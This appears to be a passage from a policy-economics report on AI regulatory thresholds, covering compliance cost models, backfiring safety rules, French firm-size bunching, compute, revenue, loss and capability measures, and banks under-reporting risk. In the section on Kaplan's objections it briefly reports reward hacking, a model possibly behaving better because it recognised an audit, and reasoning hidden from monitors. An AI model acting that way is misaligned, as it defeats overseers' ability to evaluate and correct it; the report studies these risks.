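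The table assumes that a model just below the threshold is as dangerous as the planned one. If the weaker model is safer, staying below also reduces expected damages, which makes crossing slightly less attractive.

### Stay below, cross, or move the threshold

What the developer would like best is to release the planned model with no checkpoint at all. Compared with that, each of its options has a cost:

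- *V* is the value it gives up by keeping the model below the threshold, mainly revenue from customers who would have paid for a more capable one.
- *C* is the extra cost of crossing and complying, here $381 million.
- *M* is the cost of getting the threshold or the reading moved far enough that the planned model escapes the checkpoint.

The developer stays below the threshold, crosses it or gets it moved, whichever costs least. If the planned model would earn $200 million more than a weaker one, and moving the threshold would cost more than that, the developer stays below. If the planned model would earn $1 billion more, the developer crosses, pays the $381 million and gains $619 million, unless moving the threshold would cost less. If moving the threshold would cost only $50 million, the developer does that in either case.

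So $381 million is the most this developer would give up to avoid the checkpoint, either in model value or in spending on influence. But influence can fail, and the developer would then have spent the money and still face the checkpoint. With a one in four chance of success, it would spend at most a quarter of the $381 million, or $95 million.

A change in the law spares every developer that the threshold covers. One successful campaign could save five developers like this one a total of $1.9 billion, though each would prefer the others to pay for it. A favourable reading of the existing law helps only the developer that obtains it, so the others have no reason to help pay for it, but it may be much cheaper to get.

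Suppose the developer could report a false reading, with a 10% chance that an inspector finds out, makes it comply and fines it. The fine would have to exceed about $3.4 billion, nine times the cost of crossing, for honesty to be cheaper. If better inspection raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of $381 million would be enough.

In California, a developer that writes its own threshold of dangerous capability can revise it by publishing its reasons within 30 days. Its *M* is then the dollar value of the resulting harm to its reputation and staff morale and of the added legal risk. If that is less than $381 million, the developer in the example has no financial reason to comply with the threshold rather than rewrite it.

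The strength of liability also affects the decision. The same checkpoint would impose different costs on the three developers from the earlier example:

| Developer | Extra cost of crossing | Extra safety investment | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets above $100 billion, certain to pay | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assets of $20 billion, certain to pay | $381 million | $161 million | $400 million |
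| Assets of $20 billion, even chance of paying | $440 million | $230 million | $900 million |

The richest developer already spends $230 million on safety because it fears being sued, so the checkpoint only delays it. The developer that victims probably could not sue spends nothing on safety until the checkpoint forces it to. The checkpoint therefore prevents the most harm where liability is weakest, which is also where a developer would pay the most to avoid the checkpoint. This gap between developers also affects competition, but it would make enforcement harder even if there were no rivals.

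A stricter checkpoint can even reduce safety investment. Under the full checkpoint, the developer that would lose $200 million by staying below still does so, and it spends $69 million on safety, the same as it would with no checkpoint. If the regulator dropped the wait, crossing would add only $81 million in costs, less than the $200 million loss, so the developer would cross and spend $230 million on safety. With a 20-day wait, crossing would add $181 million and the developer would still cross, but with a 30-day wait it would stay below.

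A strict checkpoint that stops a developer from building a model hasn't necessarily failed, since its purpose may be to keep dangerous models from being built. Whether it achieves this depends on whether the quantity the threshold measures rises and falls with the danger.

### When the wait is worth its cost

Demanding more safety investment benefits society in the example, because the extra $161 million lowers the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, which prevents $400 million of expected harm.

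The wait is harder to justify. If lost profit fairly measures society's loss, the wait costs $300 million, and the whole checkpoint costs $461 million to prevent $400 million of harm. Society would do better to keep the spending requirement and drop the wait, unless waiting itself lowers the risk or lost profit overstates the social loss.

Waiting could lower the risk in ways that spending can't. Some faults show up only after weeks of use by testers, and banks or hospitals might use the time to repair weaknesses that the new model had found in their software. But in the example, only $100 million of expected harm remains after the developer spends its $230 million, so even a wait that removed all of it would not be worth the $300 million cost. If an accident could do $1 trillion of harm instead of $100 billion, the same remaining chance of one would amount to $1 billion of expected harm,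 and a wait that cut it by 30% would break even.

Lost profit overstates the social loss when customers switch to a rival during the wait, because the rival gains much of what the developer loses. If society loses $1 million a day, the 60-day wait costs it $60 million, and cutting the remaining $100 million of expected harm by 60% is enough to justify it. But lost profit can also understate the social loss, because a laboratory that would have used the model to find a new drug might have gained far more than it paid. If every developer has to wait at once, customers have no comparable model to turn to, so the delay costs them more.

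A much simpler model of an AI race shows how the answer depends on speed. In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, developers can skip precautions and work *s* times as fast, but then run a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time they copy whichever strategy earns more. When the prize for finishing first dwarfs everything earned along the way, the developers as a group do better with precautions if

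*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

but copying leads them to take precautions only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The difference arises because a developer that skips precautions takes the whole prize from a careful rival. If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, regulation raises the developers' combined gains when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take precautions without regulation, and below 33%, they lose more by slowing down for precautions than they gain by avoiding setbacks.

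Those percentages should not guide policy on catastrophes, because Han and colleagues measure welfare only by the average gains of the developers in the race. A 1% risk would fall well within the range where going faster raises welfare in their model, even if the accident did $100 billion of damage to people outside the race. Their model is still useful for showing that a compulsory wait helps the developers themselves only when competition would otherwise push them to go faster than is good for them as a group.

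### Rules on the maker and rules on those who adapt the model

The developer in the example builds and releases its model alone. But many models reach the public through other companies, which adapt them for uses such as a bank's help desk or a medical app. The law can then place a safety requirement on the developer, the adapting company or both, and each may do less about safety if the other is required to do more.

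This is the subject of Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their simplest model has one maker and one adapter, who first agree on how to split the revenue. The maker brings the model to a safety level *b*₀, and the adapter then raises it to *b*₁. Revenue grows with the final level, because customers will pay for a safer product. Costs grow with the square of what each company adds, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive. If the maker's share is *d*, and the remaining constants are all 1, the two companies earn

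maker: *d* · *b*₁ − *b*₀²

adapter: (1 − *d*) · *b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

With an equal split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25, the final level is 0.50, and each earns 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product was already slightly safer than that, and the rule lowers its safety to 0.49. The maker knows that the adapter must reach 0.49 from wherever it starts, so the maker stops investing in safety and its earnings rise to 0.245. The adapter has to make the whole investment in safety and earns only 0.005. In the paper's version of the example, the two companies also renegotiate how they split the revenue. The maker ends up with 88% of it, and the final safety level is again 0.49.

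The drop can be larger than the one from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, the same formulas imply that the maker gives up its safety work under any requirement above 0.375. A requirement of 0.38 would therefore cut the final safety level by almost a quarter. A requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.50 raises safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form, some weak requirement on the adapter backfires, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. They also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Requirements backfired in some of these games too, when they were weak and fell mainly on the adapter.

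Requirements on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the maker must reach 0.5 and the adapter must reach 1, final safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than with no regulation. Each company gains from the other's safety work but pays for its own, so neither would do this much if the other only promised to follow. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. A requirement on the maker alone also helps. If the maker must reach 0.3, the adapter still adds its usual 0.25, and the product reaches 0.55.

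A weak rule on adapters can backfire by leading the maker to withdraw its investment in safety, but only if the maker was already investing. In the model, it invests because customers pay for safety. Customers probably do pay for a chatbot that gives sound advice, but they have less reason to pay to protect strangers from a computer worm. If neither customers nor the courts give the maker a reason to prevent such harm, it has no safety investment to withdraw.

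*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which backfiring does not occur. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines or lost reputation from such accidents. Both the agencies and the provider can make accidents rarer by training the AI model on more safety data, though each further batch helps less than the last. The provider's data helps every agency, but it suits each agency's work less well than the agency's own data.

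The provider invests first and then bargains with each firm over the fee. Next, the firms add their own safety training, and finally they compete for customers. Each firm has a target level of safety that depends on what accidents cost it, and it trains enough to make up any shortfall in what the provider supplies.

Suppose the target is 100 and the provider supplies 40, so each firm adds 60. If the law makes the provider supply 70, each firm adds only 30 and the total is still 100. A rule on the provider raises the total only if it requires more than 100, and so does a rule on the firms, unless the provider was already going beyond the target. Tsoy's summary describes such rules as leading to higher safety investment, but the proofs show only that the total never falls and that it rises once the rule is strict enough. Strict rules also cut profits, so firms may stop using the model or the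 provider may leave the market.

A weak rule on adapters reduces safety in Laufer and colleagues' model but not in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler cost curve in Laufer's model and to its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems to matter most. In Laufer's model, the companies fix their revenue shares before anyone invests, so the developer gets nothing for saving the adapter work. In Tsoy's, the developer settles its fee after investing and can charge more for a model that needs less work to meet the rule. It therefore still has a reason to invest when the law requires adapters to reach a certain level of safety. A long contract with fixed revenue shares would resemble Laufer's model, and a price list that the developer revises with each release would be closer to Tsoy's.

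In Tsoy's basic model, only the downstream firms pay for accidents, but in an extension, the provider is liable too. If the law divides the existing liability between them, safety investment stays the same, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. If the law adds new liability, accidents become more expensive, which encourages safety investment, but the whole business also becomes less profitable, which discourages it. The first effect is larger when safety training can prevent most accidents.

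Both models assume perfect enforcement, and neither has a threshold that a company could stay below. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risk. The models are therefore most useful for predicting how companies divide the work of preventing ordinary harms once a rule applies to them. They give little guidance on whether the $20 billion developer would cross a threshold.

### Bunching at 49 employees

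A threshold like the one in the worked example should cause models to cluster just below it, an effect economists call *bunching*. A model barely over the threshold triggers the same $381 million as one ten times larger. Suppose each extra 10% of computing power beyond the threshold adds $50 million to a model's value, after the cost of training. A developer that planned to go 50% over would gain $250 million, less than the $381 million, so it stops just short. One that planned to go 100% over would gain $500 million, so it crosses. No developer trains a model between the threshold and a point about 76% above it.

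The best-known case is French labour law, which for many years required a firm that reached 50 employees to set up a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, including roughly 200,000 manufacturers. They found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

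To estimate a cost from the drop, they used the fact that firm sizes normally follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls in a regular way as size increases. The French data departed from this pattern around the threshold, with a bulge up to 49 employees and a valley just above. Large firms were also scarcer than the pattern predicted, even far above 50 employees. The bulge and valley show that some firms held back from crossing. The shortage of larger firms suggests a cost that grows with each worker, since a single fixed charge would not make a firm of 500 hire fewer people.

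In Garicano and colleagues' model, the manager of a growing firm makes the same comparison as the AI developer. A better manager could run a bigger firm, and so gives up more by stopping at 49 employees. At some level of ability, stopping and crossing are equally profitable, and every manager above that level crosses. They estimate from the distribution of firm sizes that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

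The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP. Much of this loss arises because French wages cannot fall far enough to offset the cost of the rules, so some workers lose their jobs. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%. Both figures measure only lost output and leave out any benefits of the rules, such as safer workplaces.

These estimates assume that the tax records are accurate, but firms declare their own number of employees in them. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the number from payroll records, which employers can't easily falsify because an error can bring a heavy fine. The spike at 49 employees disappeared in the payroll records.

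Many firms had shrunk only on paper. About 50% of firms just below the threshold and about 70% of those just above it declared fewer employees than they had. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

Firms faced no penalty for a wrong number on the tax form. The number that would have triggered most of the duties was hard to calculate and not public, so a union looking for firms that ought to have a works council could see only the declared size. As a result, the duties in practice depended on what firms declared. The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared number passed 49. In the terms of the developer's choice, *M* was close to zero, and these firms under-reported their size instead of cutting staff.

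Garicano and colleagues noticed that the jump was fainter in payroll data, but they obtained similar costs from either source because their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms and much less on the spike. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) studied the under-reporting more fully in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. They compared firms on either side of the threshold and followed those that had under-declared. They found signs of only limited effects on growth, and conclude that studies assuming full compliance may have overestimated the cost.

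The evidence of misreporting is strong. How much the rules slowed real growth is less certain, and 2.3% looks closer to a high estimate than a middle one. The more useful lesson for a regulator is that one could learn almost nothing about the firms' actual size from a large spike in the declared numbers.

### What bunching could reveal about AI

Cohere, which builds language models, warned in *The Limits of Thresholds* that thresholds based on computing power could likewise encourage AI developers to game them. An AI equivalent of the French study would sort models by the computing power used in training and look for a cluster just below 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law begins to apply.

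There are far too few models for this to work as it did in France. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated to be above that level. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, compared with 200,000 manufacturers in France. A handful of companies will have trained most of these models, so four or five models just below the threshold might reflect one company's budget, or chance. A lower threshold would give researchers more models to study, since the same paper forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

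The measurements are also rough. Epoch AI can count only publicly announced models whose computing power it can estimate. When Garicano and colleagues simulated size measurements that were typically off by a factor of about 1.6, the bulge below the threshold became almost impossible to see. Outsiders would have no way of telling if a developer stopped 5% short of 10^26 operations.

Even a clear cluster of models just below the threshold might have an innocent cause. Developers increasingly improve their models by training them on the output of larger models, on synthetic data, or on reasoning tasks after the first stage of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that rules often fail to count the computing power these methods use. A model may therefore fall below the threshold because its developer found a cheaper way to train it.

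The timing would help to separate these explanations. If the pile appeared only after lawmakers announced the threshold, with a gap just above it, and both moved when lawmakers changed the number, researchers could reasonably conclude that developers were avoiding the threshold. They would still need a second source, comparable to the French payroll records, to tell whether developers had trained smaller models or only reported smaller numbers. They would also need evidence on safety, because a developer that stops just short of the threshold may have avoided building something dangerous, or may have built something equally dangerous and skipped the tests.

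A smooth distribution of models around the threshold would not show that developers accept the rule. If a checkpoint requires little more than a published report, crossing it is too small a burden to make anyone hold back a valuable model. And if developers have persuaded lawmakers to set the threshold above any model they plan to build, none of them has to limit a model or falsify a measurement to stay below it. This influence would not produce a cluster of models just below the threshold or a gap just above it. To detect it, researchers would have to compare successive drafts of the rule and find out who asked for the changes.

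## What thresholds measure and who takes the reading

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is before it has done harm, so every threshold relies on a proxy. Legislators have mostly chosen computing power and revenue. AI companies are now debating three others: how well a model predicts text, how well it scores on tests, and how much of the companies' own research AI does.

### Counting operations

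A developer can estimate how many additions and multiplications it will take to train a model before training starts. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (words or pieces of words) it will read, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters that reads 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just short of 10^26. Computing power appeals to legislatures mainly because the number is available early and comes from records that an inspector could check against chips and electricity bills.

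But ordinary engineering decisions also change the number. If the same model used only a quarter of its parameters for each token, as many modern designs do, the total would fall to 2.4 × 10^25. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what counts as training. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage, pretraining, accounted for 90 to 99% of the computing power used in training, according to Epoch AI. The second stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success, has since become much larger. California's SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The model at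 9.6 × 10^25 would therefore cross 10^26 if its developer spent another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's, and the act's preamble also counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 operations generating synthetic data with a large model, and the same amount training a small model on it. The small model exceeds the EU threshold only because the operations used to generate the data count. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer there could reasonably leave those operations out.

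In Europe, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must take extra steps to assess and reduce that risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

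The right to argue lets the Commission correct for a crude measure, but the developer has most of the evidence and a strong incentive to argue. For the developer in the worked example, escaping a checkpoint was worth $381 million. If preparing the argument cost $2 million, even a 1% chance of success would make it worthwhile.

### Capable models below 10^26

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer. Kaplan included the disclosure in his reply to OpenAI, and his co-founder Sam McCandlish announced it the same day. McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning (cited in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so a narrow definition of training does not explain the low totals.

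California and New York both used a threshold of 10^26 at the time of the disclosure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In California, one model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer, but the company must publish a report at launch only for *frontier models*, those that are above the threshold themselves. The statute therefore doesn't require Anthropic to publish a report when it launches a Claude model below 10^26, however capable the model is.

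The duty to report serious incidents has the same gap, because it applies to frontier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN's comment suggested that Anthropic's largest models might still have exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer, and the gap affects only its smaller models. A company that never exceeded 10^26 operations or planned to would not be a frontier developer, no matter how capable its models or how high its revenue. Such cases could become common. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that number in any one training run.

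McCandlish says people have generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic uses. In a note that Willison (2025) posted, a writer says Anthropic told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Companies keep how much computing power they use secret for competitive reasons, so a regulator that relied on public estimates could have wrongly thought the law covered some models.

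Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. A lower threshold would close much of the gap for now, but it would also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, about two years of progress would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold.

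A law could instead measure how much computing power a company uses to improve AI, in total, over many runs and experiments. Kaplan still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so this total may be a better measure of a company's progress than the size of one run. It is hard to decide what to include. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety research and product work, so that a limit does not discourage it, but they want doubtful cases to count. Otherwise a company could escape the limit by describing its research differently.

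### Revenue

Accountants have far more experience measuring revenue than anyone has measuring AI. California counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates for the previous calendar year, so a company cannot get below the $500 million threshold just by moving its sales into a subsidiary.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, like California's law. Fortune (2026) describes the Illinois law as building on both states' laws and adding an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, a draft bill in Congress would make the three states' approach federal, so these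 definitions may come to apply nationwide.

The change in New York made the measure easier to check but a weaker sign of danger. Spending on training at least reflects what a company is building, whereas revenue reflects what it sold last year. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing, or a company that used its best model only for its own research, could train the most capable model in the world without becoming a large frontier developer. Even a company whose sales jumped from $400 million to $2 billion in one year would not count as large until the next year.

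Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply. But a company with little revenue may also have few assets, and in the worked example the developers least able to pay for harm spent the least on safety. A revenue threshold can therefore remove the checkpoint where liability is weakest. California partly addresses this by requiring smaller frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, though not a safety framework. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which companies the law should cover is still one of the main choices in implementing it.

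### OpenAI's case for pretraining loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its *loss* is high when it predicts badly. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*₁ in the first position, *p*₂ in the second and so on, its loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) · (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. At 50%, its loss would be 0.69. *Perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power *L*, gives the same information on another scale.

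Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a common measure for the industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors, while other methods mostly put the resulting intelligence to use. Loss therefore summarises broad ability in one number. It also keeps falling after models have mastered the standard tests, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Most importantly for a checkpoint, it might warn of abilities nobody has thought to test for.

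Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when OpenAI's measure falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at 0.761 in November, and an unreleased model was at 0.732. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

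How soon such a limit would matter depends on how fast loss keeps falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a developer would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in under three months and to 0.68 in about four. At the slower rate, it would take roughly a year and a half to reach 0.70 and two and a half years to reach 0.68. The faster rate is based on less than a year of releases. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

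That text is OpenAI's own code, which it kept out of training. Keeping the text secret prevents models from seeing it in advance, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. The loss per token is 1.2 for a model that divides the sentence into 10 tokens, but 0.8 for one that divides it into 15. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a text, keep it secret from everyone training a model, and trust whoever held it.

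### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but he has three objections to basing a limit on loss.

His first objection is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. He compared loss with an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The figures below come from 机器之心 and from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Each company measures loss on its own text, so the OpenAI and Claude losses are not comparable.

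| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their loss was almost the same. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do.

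His second objection is that a limit would give developers a reason to report a worse loss, which they could easily do. Customers pay for the finished model, so a developer could make training choices that raised the loss without making the product less useful. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because a limit would make some legitimate choices more attractive than others. Getting a lower score on broad capability tests is harder, because the developer has to make its product worse or lie about the result.

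The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments that reward models for completing tasks, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the reward instead of the task. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models in an automated audit of misbehaviour, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67.

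He calls this evidence preliminary, and it is thin. The four models come from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. OpenAI worries, by contrast, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes the model harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the AI systems doing the monitoring to improve as well.

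The first objection is the strongest, because OpenAI's own models illustrate it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much it matters. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The 52% figure might be higher under a real limit, since companies would move researchers and computing power into whatever the limit left free. It might also be lower, if developers of open-weight models had been learning from the outputs of stronger models that the limit would hold back. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time gained to find better training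 methods.

Loss can still be useful for a checkpoint. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, so it can trigger an inspection before reinforcement learning starts, but a high loss shouldn't exempt anyone because it is poor evidence that the model is weak. Pachocki's proposal is compatible with this, since he would base limits on other measurements too. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

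### Tests of capability

Capability tests measure the danger most directly. If lawmakers worry that a model could break into a bank's network, a tester can give it a copy of one and see whether it gets in. General scores are less informative. A model can gain points by improving at mathematics, and the scale depends on how statisticians combine the tests, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not represent the same improvement as one from 170 to 180.

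The result also depends on the tester's effort, since a model usually does better with more time, better tools and several attempts. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the form available to the public, according to 机器之心. That makes comparisons between the companies unreliable, though it doesn't explain the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3. A threshold would need to specify the tools and time allowed, or a developer could get a lower reading by putting less effort into the test, even if it tested honestly.

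The result also depends on when the test is run. In November, Anthropic's most capable internal model scored 186.3, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. A checkpoint that tested models only at launch would have recorded the lower score while the company's staff were already using the stronger model.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from reproducing about 20% of the results in one test of research skills to nearly all of them in fifteen months. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, but this was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Once models reach the maximum score on a test, the test can't distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*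 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. A regulator would therefore have to keep commissioning harder tests and reconsider the threshold with each one.

A test finds only what someone looked for. Pachocki hopes that measuring loss would give warning of what tests miss, which is a good reason to use both measures.

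### AI's share of AI research

The last measure, the share of a company's AI research done by AI, concerns the company more than any single model. If AI does most of the work of building better AI, capabilities could rise faster than people can check them. That makes this share a natural trigger for a pause, particularly for those who fear *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.

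Anthropic has published several readings of how much AI contributes to its own work, and they differ. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But in a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much work with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

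A checkpoint that began when AI made researchers five times as productive would therefore already apply if the regulator measured productivity by counting code, but not if it asked the staff. Ordinary decisions about how to use Claude would also change the measurement. If engineers let it write long routine programs, its share of the code rises, even if people still choose every experiment. Using it only to suggest ideas barely raises that share, though a good idea may speed up research far more.

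Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These figures are useful for comparing one model with the next, but they don't show that Claude has better judgment than the staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the staff had gone wrong. A regulator might also hesitate to rely on a measurement in which one Claude model grades another.

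Outside evaluators with more access also struggled. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence. Anthropic now proposes to report three things regularly: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Reporting on oversight would help readers interpret AI's share of the research, because AI doing 80% of the work under close supervision is less worrying than AI doing 50% with almost none.

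### When banks measured their own risk

Banks have faced a similar situation. A bank must hold capital, money from its shareholders that can absorb losses, in proportion to the riskiness of its loans. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use fixed official risk weights or, with its supervisor's approval, its own statistical model to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. At the basic requirement of 8%, a loan of €1 million needed €80,000 of capital if its risk weight was 100%, but only €40,000 if the weight was 50%. A bank that reported less risk could therefore lend more with the same capital.

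Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the effect using German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks that adopted their own models moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. For a while, the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the fixed weights, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

The banks reported a lower chance of default for loans they assessed with their own models, yet those loans defaulted more often. In a 2014 draft of the study, the three economists found that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so a predicted rate of 2% would mean an actual rate of 2.5 to 3%. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The under-reporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it, which is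 hard to explain by honest error.

Supervisors had examined the banks' models before allowing their use, and the banks still reported too little risk. Approving a developer's method and then relying on its results could fail in the same way. The comparison fits capability tests and AI's share of research best, because measuring either one requires judgment. Measuring computing power is closer to counting, and an inspector with access to the records could repeat the count.

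Misreporting in AI would be harder to detect. Thousands of borrowers default or repay, so economists could compare the banks' predictions with what happened. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, and a developer that underestimated a 1% risk could go years without an event that revealed the error. The incentive to misreport is also more concentrated, because a developer gains only if a lower reading takes it below the threshold, whereas every reduction in reported risk let a bank hold less capital. A regulator should therefore look hardest at readings just below the threshold.

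Developers have one reason to report honestly that the banks lacked. Nobody buys a loan because it looks risky, but customers and investors want capable models, so a developer that reports a weak result to a regulator may have to report it to them too. This incentive works only if the regulator sees the same test of the same model as customers and investors do. A regulator could compare a developer's reports with its advertising, much as the economists compared the banks' risk estimates with their interest rates, but it would learn little about a model the developer uses only in-house.

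## Thresholds that developers write or propose

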